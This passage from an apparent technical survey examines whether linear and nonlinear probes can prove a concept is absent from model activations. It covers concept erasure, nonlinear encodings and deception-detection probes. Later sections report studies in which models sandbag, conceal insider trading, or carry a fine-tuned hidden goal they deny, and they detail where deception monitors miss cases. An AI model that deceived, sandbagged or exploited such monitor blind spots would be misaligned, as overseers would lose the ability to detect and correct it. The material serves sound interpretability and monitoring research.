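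Avitan and colleagues compared these methods while limiting how much accuracy each could lose on a second task, such as predicting profession. The next table shows how many points more accurate a newly trained network still was than always guessing the most common label, averaged over the cases in which the method stayed within the limit. The last column counts the cases in which the network came within half a point of that baseline. MANCE++ applies LEACE and the covariance edit before MANCE.

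| Method | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 10 points | At chance, limit of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.6 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 35 of 39 |

The zero for MANCE++ is probably too optimistic. For methods that produce a series of edits, Avitan and colleagues reported the edit with the best test result, which favours low figures. They also tested MANCE with the same general type of network it trains against. The kernel erasers had protected far better against the classifiers they trained against than against a neural network, so MANCE may also protect less well against other types of classifier. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured recovery with a fixed type of probe and don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

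Simai and colleagues offer a theorem that covers all readouts. In their method, an encoder turns an activation X into a code Z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from Z and the concept label C. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes an estimate of the statistical dependence between Z and C. The theorem assumes that C and an independent remainder U together determine X, and that different pairs (U, C) always give different activations. If Z is independent of C and the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, then

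I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C) = H(U) − 0.

If Z is independent of C, as the theorem assumes, the code therefore keeps all the information in the activation except the concept. But that independence is itself what would make the concept unrecoverable. Training can only reduce an estimate of the dependence between Z and C, and Simai and colleagues say that training isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions.

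They tested their codes using neural networks with five hidden layers, training each three times and keeping the highest accuracy. In their version of the biographies, 53.7% of the subjects are men. After erasure, the probes predicted gender with about 56% accuracy for BERT, 57% for DeepSeek, 58% for GPT-2 and 63% for LLaMA, roughly two to nine points better than always guessing that the subject is a man. For BERT, the codes still allowed about 74% accuracy on profession, compared with 56–61% for Obliviator at a similar level of erasure.

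These accuracies mean little without the majority-class baseline. In one of the tweet datasets, 63.1% of tweets are in the same dialect, so a probe with 63% accuracy would do no better than always guessing that dialect. In another, the two dialects are equally common, so the same accuracy would clearly show that information about dialect had leaked.

The results also depend on the probe's strength. Simai and colleagues warn that much earlier work used scikit-learn's default network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units, and that such weak probes underestimate how much of the concept remains. Saillenfest and Lemberger used scikit-learn's networks, so a stronger probe might recover more after LEOPARD than they reported.

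### Whether the probe finds the concept or computes it

A powerful nonlinear probe might compute the concept from other information in the activation, even if the model never did. This is a serious worry for language models. If Nikolaou and colleagues are right that different prompts almost always give different activations, a good enough classifier could in principle recover the prompt from the activation and classify its toxicity from the prompt alone. Deleting one direction would probably not prevent this.

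A probe could also infer the concept from something correlated with it. Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. An edit that fully preserved the topic would therefore leave toxicity at least that predictable.

The objection is strongest for large probes, such as those with five hidden layers. It is weaker for the GloVe result, where one hidden layer was enough for 97% accuracy, and for the language models where two covariance directions accounted for about half of the recovery. A network's own next layers could plausibly do calculations of this size.

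Even if the probe computes the concept itself, its only input is the activation, so the activation must contain the necessary information. The objection therefore can't support the claim that the activations carry no information about the concept, only a weaker one, that the concept is absent in the sense of being hard to decode with a stated family of readouts. In the cases above, that family would have to exclude small neural networks.

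### Whether the model uses what the probe recovers

Alternatively, the probe may recover information that the rest of the network doesn't use, and in that sense the concept could still be absent.

*LEACE* provides some support for this. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, refitting the edit at each layer because changes to earlier layers affect later activations. LLaMA 7B's next-token prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore relied on something that linear erasure removes, whether part of speech or a correlate, and could not make up for it with the nonlinear information that remained.

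But LLaMA was trained on unedited activations, in which part of speech was linearly readable, so learning to read it any other way would have helped little. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with these edits would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

Their experiments on BERT are also ambiguous. Erasing part of speech from a single layer had only a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8, and the largest effect was at layer 11. Word prediction may not have depended on that information in the earlier layers, or the later layers may have reconstructed part of speech from what was left.

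To settle the matter, one would have to change what the nonlinear probe reads and observe the output.

Neither objection helps someone who wants to know whether the input contains the concept. Once the experimenter has deleted a toxicity probe's direction from the activations, the probe gives all texts the same score, whether toxic or harmless.

### Erased overall but readable within a group

Linear erasure equalizes averages over a whole dataset, but a verified region may contain only a small part of it. In the exactly-one example, no linear readout beats a constant guess over all four activations. But in the region where h₂ is 0, the concept is present exactly when h₁ is 1, so a linear probe on h₁ detects it perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to show that activation and concept can be completely independent overall but dependent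 within a group.

They also prove that some leakage within groups is unavoidable when the concept is associated with a task that the activations still support. Their main example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

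Suppose that, after erasure, a linear score for the diagnosis averages 1 point higher when the lung has collapsed, whether or not the X-ray shows a tube. If the tube made no other difference to the score, X-rays with a tube would average 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77 points higher than those without. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, X-rays with a tube must average 0.77 points lower, which makes the tube partly predictable from the score.

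He and colleagues report that chest tubes remained detectable within diagnosis groups after LEACE. An attacker who used only the edited activations did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so a test over the whole dataset would have suggested that the activations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. They found the same kind of leakage in all four image models they tested on pairs of facial attributes. Their variant of LEACE removes the linear signal within each task group, but in doing so it must leave a difference between the overall averages.

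The same effect may explain a result on the biographies. Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier recognized a profession correctly for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158. The gap is measured between men and women in the same profession, so it can persist even when their averages over all professions are equal.

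The edit also makes the averages exactly equal only on the data used to fit it. On new data, the squared difference between them typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, as He and colleagues show.

Tests with nonlinear probes have a similar limitation. Avitan and colleagues used 2,400 test examples per case, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. A test of this size would probably miss a concept that is readable in only 1% of inputs, and a verified region could consist entirely of those inputs.

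## Studies of concepts encoded where a fixed probe does not look

In the erasure experiments, researchers edited the activations so that linear probes would fail. Networks may also encode concepts out of a linear probe's reach without such editing, though a popular view is that they mostly don't. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and an activation's position along that direction gives the concept's strength. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) discusses a weak version of the hypothesis, in which networks encode some concepts this way, and a strong version, in which they encode all concepts this way.

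The weak version isn't enough to prove absence, because the linking premise requires the hypothesis to hold for the particular concept, along the direction the probe reads, on every input in the region that has the concept. This is hard to check for toxicity because people disagree about which texts are toxic. It is much easier to check for a board game, where a short program can compute the true board state from the moves.

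### A network that predicts Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, without the rules or the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, since a model trained without the games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time.

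Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. Linear probes on an untrained network did only slightly worse, with errors of 26.7% to 28.9%. On the trained network, probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer.

The linear probes' errors were nearly all about colour. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so 47% of squares are occupied. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong on 23.5% of all squares, which is close to the linear probes' error rate.

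Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board at all, it did not do so in a simple linear form. They also showed that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. When they adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network and changed only the labels. It labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly. The table shows each probe's error at its best layer.

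| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and let p be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Whose turn | Disc | m | p | Colour |
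|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | mine | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

A disc is black when m and p agree, so colour has the same structure as the exactly-one example. The best linear probe for "black" therefore always outputs 0.5 if the four cases are equally likely.

With a threshold of 0.6, a verifier could prove that this probe never detects a black disc, and someone who trusted the probe would conclude that the square is never black. The same proof works for a white probe. Both proofs would be correct, yet someone who trusted both probes would conclude that an occupied square holds neither a black nor a white disc. The real probes' scores weren't exactly constant, and a careful user wouldn't trust a probe that is wrong on a fifth of all squares. But the user might still wrongly infer from the probe's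 failure that the network doesn't track colour.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the directions they found. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction to the activations, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left alone. Other work supports the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 90.8% to 99.5% accurate. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

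A proven bound on the better probe, "mine", can rule out black discs only if it is black's turn at every position in the region. The probe also has an error rate of 0.4% per square, so about 23% of boards would have at least one error if errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops near the end of the game, so a region of late positions would probably have a higher error rate than average.

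They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white had seemed like the natural labels to people. They also give the example of a network that stores the square of a distance, which counts as a linear representation if we take the concept to be the squared distance, but not if we take it to be the distance itself. In Othello, researchers could try another set of labels and check it against the true board, but for a concept like toxicity, it is much less clear which other labels to try.

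### Two features on one direction

Relabelling doesn't always help. A 2026 AI safety puzzle uses a small classifier that reports eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or names a country. In one hidden layer, linear probes detect seven of the eight with an AUC of at least 0.995. For the country feature, a linear probe's AUC is 0.487, about chance, while a small neural network reaches 0.987. No pair of the other features, combined with "and", "or" or "exactly one of", matches the country label on more than 51.2% of texts.

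The classifier stores countries on the direction that it uses for food. Whether the projection onto this direction is positive or negative shows whether the text mentions food. How far it lies from zero shows whether the text names a country, with values near zero meaning that it does. The squared projection alone predicts countries with an AUC of 0.976. Simplified numbers show what this does to a linear probe:

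| Mentions food | Names a country | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 2 |
| yes | yes | 0.5 |
| no | yes | −0.5 |
| no | no | −2 |

A linear score along this direction rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so if it is below the threshold at both 2 and −2, it is below the threshold everywhere in between. Any linear probe that avoids false alarms here therefore misses every country.

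Someone who knew the encoding could prove that countries are absent by showing that the projection stays above 1, or stays below −1, throughout the region. But a user would first have to discover that the encoding depends on the projection's distance from zero, which they couldn't learn from the linear probe's score. Because the example is a puzzle, it shows that such an encoding is possible but not how common it is.

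### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts take up several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that don't split into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it separates into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent parts of a location. A circle can't be split this way, because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other.

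Engels et al. (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

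Suppose the days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0).

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Suppose the concept is "the text names a day", but every training example that names a day names Monday. The probe might then use only the first coordinate, with a threshold of 0.5. Over a region of texts that name Wednesday to Saturday, the score never exceeds −0.22. A verifier can easily prove this bound, even though every text in the region names a day. Choosing another direction in this plane doesn't help, because every direction points away from some of the days.

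In real models, a linear probe might still detect that a text names a day of the week, using a further direction that Engels and colleagues call intensity. This direction corresponds to the radius of the circle, so the overall shape is closer to a cone.

A linear probe can't reliably detect a concept such as "Tuesday or Friday" from the circle of weekdays alone. The straight line from Tuesday to Friday crosses the line from Monday to Thursday inside the circle. If a linear score is below the threshold on Monday and Thursday, it is also below the threshold where the lines cross, and therefore on at least one of Tuesday and Friday. Any probe that avoids false alarms therefore misses at least one of the two days. However, a full activation has hundreds of other dimensions, and some of them might separate the days.

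Engels and colleagues still consider such features linear in one sense, because they lie in a space of a few dimensions that linear readouts can find. One could replace the single probe with seven, each pointing at a different day, and prove a bound on each one's output. A day scores 1 on its own probe and 0.62 on its neighbours' probes, so a threshold of 0.95 separates them. But a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday would score 0.90 on both, so all seven bounds could hold there.

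Such points matter only if the model uses the space between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a day moves the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moves it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a small effect of the same kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. They conclude that the model has seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. A shift of 6.3 degrees would lower Monday's score only to 0.99, so the seven probes would still work.

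When a text left two days equally likely, the activation's radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the text made the day certain. A Monday that would have scored 1 would then score about 0.75, below the threshold, even though the text still mentions Monday.

Context has an even larger effect. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues replaced only the day in each excerpt, trying each of the other six. All seven points mostly moved together, and subtracting their average reduced the scatter to 0.23. If the preceding words move every day by 0.65 in the direction opposite to Monday, Monday scores 0.35 on its own probe. In a context with no shift, Tuesday scores 0.62 on that probe. Any fixed threshold low enough to detect Monday in the first context would therefore also detect Tuesday in the second, even though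 the seven days keep their arrangement.

### Values stored by size

A network can also reuse one direction for several values by storing them at different scales. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to memorize up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary, so they had to store every token and its position in a single activation.

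Suppose a network stores two letters, each A or B, in one number. B adds 10 in the first position and 1 in the second, and A adds nothing.

| Sequence | Stored number | Is the second letter B? |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | no |
| AB | 1 | yes |
| BA | 10 | no |
| BB | 11 | yes |

The number determines both letters, just as a decimal number determines its digits. But the linear probe with the lowest squared error for "the second letter is B" gives all four sequences scores between 0.44 and 0.56. Every score is therefore below a threshold of 0.6, even though the second letter is B in half of the sequences. Other linear probes also fail, since any linear score below the threshold at 0 and 10 is also below it at 1. Reading the second letter requires a nonlinear step, which is to subtract 10 if the number is at least 10 and then look at what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of encoding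 an onion, because one has to peel off the larger values to reach the smaller ones.

Researchers tested how the network stores tokens by trying to replace them. The first method was based on the assumption that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions that can be edited independently. For the second, they searched for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third, the onion method, added the difference between two tokens, scaled according to position. The table shows how often each edit made the network repeat the intended sequence.

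| Numbers in the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Even the two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they had evidently stored the tokens. A failed linear edit might only mean that the search for subspaces had failed, so Csordás and colleagues applied the search to small networks that produced the sequence in a different way, and it succeeded.

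These experiments edited activations rather than fitting probes, so they don't give an error rate for a linear probe. But they show that a network can learn a non-linear encoding without anyone designing it. The larger networks used linear subspaces, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to do so when they have enough dimensions. It is unclear whether this holds for language models, which have thousands of dimensions but probably represent many more concepts than that.

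### A direction that reverses during a conversation

In the example with two types of input, the concept had a different direction in each type. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a language model can also keep the same direction but reverse its meaning partway through a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model Gemma 3 27B each question with both possible answers. They trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the activation at the word "yes" or "no". They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones.

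The probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which correlates with truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to score true answers higher in both. They tested it over two prewritten conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model talks about chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The probe kept working on general science questions throughout, but on questions about the conversation's topic it came to score false answers higher than true ones.

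Suppose we use such a probe to detect false answers, with a threshold of 0.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | −2 | 2 |
| Later, on its topic | 1 | −1 |

At the start, the probe separates the answers perfectly. Later, if a region contains only false answers on the topic, every score is −1 and a verifier can prove that the probe detects nothing. The user would wrongly conclude that the region contains no false answers. Retesting the probe with general science questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the probe still works on those.

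The reversal also occurred when the model itself took part in the conversation, and in other model families. With a script in which two AI systems argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be adopting a role the conversation calls for.

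On that reading, the model may still represent what is true along some other direction, and the probe may have found a correlate after all. The experiments don't settle this. Either way, the probe misses false answers. Lampinen and colleagues warn that finding a conversation on the "factual" side of a model's representations doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. They chose conversations likely to produce large changes, so the results don't show how often reversals happen in ordinary use.

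### How often a linear probe is enough

Despite these exceptions, linear probes work well for many concepts. They could decode seven of the eight features in the puzzle, and the Othello board once researchers had the right labels. Engels and colleagues list others that earlier studies found in language models, including whether a statement is true, the latitude and longitude of places, and the years people were born and died.

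There are plausible reasons for networks to favour linear encodings. Nanda and colleagues suggest that one reason is that each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can easily pick out whichever linear features it needs. Lampinen and colleagues mention another explanation, based on experiments with artificial data: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that predicts text benefits from tracking which kind it is reading.

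Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, measured how much nonlinear probes add in detecting harmful prompts. They extended a linear probe with products of up to five numbers from the activation, and also tested small neural networks. A probe with products of two numbers could already read the countries in the puzzle. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of its detections that are correct.

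| Model | Linear | Neural network | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.5% |

On average, the polynomial improved on the linear probe by less than 1.5 points on every model, so a linear readout can recover most of what these probes detect. But on particular kinds of harm, the polynomial improved accuracy by up to 10% in some models.

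Changing the test data affected scores much more than changing the type of probe. On examples held out from the training data, the linear probes had F1 scores of 95% to 98%. On the separate test set, which includes many prompts written to evade detection, they scored 10 to 12 points lower, and the nonlinear probes dropped by about as much. For harmful prompts, the linking premise seems more likely to fail because of unfamiliar inputs than because of nonlinear encodings.

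All these models learned their encodings without being trained against a probe. Such training can lower the probe's score without removing the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

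## Tests of probes in language models

Proving that a model isn't deceiving anyone would require a deception probe that scores every deceptive answer in the region at or above the threshold. Much of the recent work builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025 to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe how it is trained in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same factual statement in both cases. A linear probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, stopping at a point such as "The blue whale is the...", so the probe can't rely on whether the full statement is true.

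Although its training data was this simple, the probe had AUCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on an evaluation). It also gave high scores to some completely honest responses. An AUC combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many deceptive answers a probe misses at the threshold used in a proof.

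### Different probes for different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to the language model Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and no other choice explained more than 3%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

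They infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. This fits the result, but the instructions also differ in their wording and in the character the model is told to play, and a probe could be detecting any of these differences.

They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment, and trained a probe on each. The table compares the probe trained on the original instructions with the best specialized probe for each dataset.

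| Test data | Original instructions (AUC) | Best specialized probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Model explicitly told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts, under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The specialized probes gained 0.108 on average, compared with 0.032 when Natarajan and colleagues used one probe for all ten datasets. They chose the best specialized probe for each dataset after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the gain. To check how much of the gain was luck, they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated data for each kind of deception, so that they knew in advance which probe should work. The matching probe beat the original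 in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8.

An AUC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so on that dataset the original probe tended to score lies lower than honest answers. Some examples suggest why. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks about known software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If lies told in such a role score low for the same reason, a verifier could prove that the probe's output stays low across a region full of these lies.

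Linear probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so a linear probe could read the information in those nine. The original probe used the wrong direction for some of them, as in the example with two types of input.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialized probes. A proof of absence would then have to bound every probe's score. This makes the linking premise easier to satisfy, because each deceptive answer only has to trigger one probe. It also makes the bounds harder to prove, because a false alarm from any probe would make that probe's bound false.

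### False alarms on honest text

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on text that looks deceptive but isn't. One probe was trained on honest and deceptive instructions, the other on role-playing scenarios. In the tests, the model was sarcastic, played a game called "wrong answers only", rehearsed an actor's line (such as a student's invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery), or translated somebody else's lie.

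Every response was honest, so every detection was a false alarm. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the sarcastic answers, the wrong-answer games and the rehearsed lines, but fewer than 36% of the translations and paraphrases. When the model answered as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-playing probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other probe flagged 4%.

These tests suggest that the probes respond to falsehood, a role-playing frame or deception as a topic, which are all correlates of deception. A deceptive answer without these correlates, such as a misleading but true statement in an ordinary business email, might score low. The tests did not measure such misses because they contained no deception, so the probe would have to be tested on answers of that kind. False alarms would not lead to a false proof of absence, since they only make the bound impossible to prove.

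### A direction that doesn't transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested how a linear probe performs on kinds of deception it wasn't trained on. They trained the probe on Llama 3.1 8B activations from role-playing scenarios, then tested it on sandbagging and on two datasets from an insider trading scenario, Confirm and Report.

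We can roughly estimate from the AUCs how many deceptive answers the probes miss by assuming that the scores of honest and deceptive answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the two means are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. A threshold that flags 1% of honest answers then catches a fraction Φ(d − 2.33) of deceptive ones.

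| Test data | AUC | Share caught at 1% false alarms, if scores follow bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Confirm | 0.874 | 24% |
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 6% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 3% |

The last column is illustrative, since real scores may have other distributions. It shows that a probe with an AUC of 0.874 can still miss three quarters of deceptive answers.

The activations again contained the information. Yoo and Skapars fitted new probes to labelled examples from each test dataset, using only the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. These probes had AUCs of 0.869 to 0.950.

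Even a probe trained only on the role-playing data could perform well if it was restricted to certain directions. A search guided by labelled test data found sets of 8 to 15 such directions on average. Probes restricted to these sets reached about 0.93 on Report and 0.83 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe relied on most did not transfer.

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose directions without any test data. They asked a language model to describe each direction from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and to judge whether it would generalize. This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on Report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Someone certifying that a new kind of deception is absent has no labelled examples of it, so they would also have to choose directions without test data.

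The sandbagging results vary widely between studies. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had an AUC above 0.96, while the same instructions gave an AUC of 0.518 on Gemma 2 9B. Model size may partly explain the difference, since Goldowsky-Dill's probes were trained on a model with 70 billion parameters, according to the report on the stress tests. The datasets and layers may also have differed.

### More training data and more expressive probes

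Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They avoid the question of intent by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Their training data, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations in which earlier text or common knowledge shows whether the model's last statement is a knowing falsehood.

They compared four kinds of probe. One averages the outputs of linear probes on different layers, and another does the same with small neural networks. Both read a single token. The other two combine information across many tokens and layers, and the most expressive of these, the axial probe, is a small transformer.

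In the main test, an AI agent received an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden task the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the experimenters asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer themselves, once as "yes" and once as "no". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers as the detection score, which removes whatever the context adds equally to both.

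The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions as text. The gap was much larger for one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, at a threshold with 1% false alarms. There, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor did.

The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. Greater expressiveness helped less consistently. On the larger models, the four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other in AUC, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the two most expressive kinds reached 0.98. All four kinds did much worse on the smallest models.

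There are two reasons to be careful about the miss rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test data, which a user wouldn't have before deployment. And the agents carried out the hidden tasks because they were told to, so the results may not apply to an agent that decides on its own to deceive.

A second test used eight versions of a model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The conversation alone doesn't reveal whether the model is lying, because the same denial can be a lie from one version and the truth from another. The axial probe's AUC was above 0.90 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to do badly at mathematics.

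One version recommended a fictional cloud provider only to users on an enterprise plan. The probe caught 94% of the cases where the model denied having this goal to an enterprise user, at a false alarm rate of about 2%, but only 2% of the cases where it gave the same denial to a user on the free plan.

Whether these are misses depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model adopts a persona that doesn't have the goal, so it isn't lying when it denies having it. If so, the low scores are correct. But an auditor who looked only at free-plan conversations would wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden goal. A verifier could prove a low bound on the probe's output over those conversations, and the model would still promote the cloud provider to enterprise customers.

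The successes also concern falsehoods, not all deception. The probes aren't designed to detect statements that are misleading but true. A low score is therefore correct when a model deceives a user only by leaving out an important fact, so a low score can't rule out deception.

The more expressive probes would also be harder to use in a proof. A linear probe adds no slack to the bound, but with a transformer probe the verifier must also bound several nonlinear layers across many tokens at once.

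### Without known cases, misses can't be counted

Measuring a probe's miss rate requires cases known to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we don't have enough such cases for strategic deception. Whether a model is strategically deceptive depends on its beliefs and goals, and researchers have no reliable way to establish either.

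One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without thinking about what they believe. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum. To find out, one would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what it takes the other person to believe.

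Another is role-play. In a scenario from MASK, a common test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. If it took the exercise to be fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

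A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get any other answer from Gemini. Gemini may have believed its false claim to be Qwen, in which case it was not lying.

Mistaken labels can make a probe's measured miss rate too high or too low. If a test labels role-play as deception, the measured rate is too high for a probe that correctly ignores role-play and too low for one that detects only role-play.

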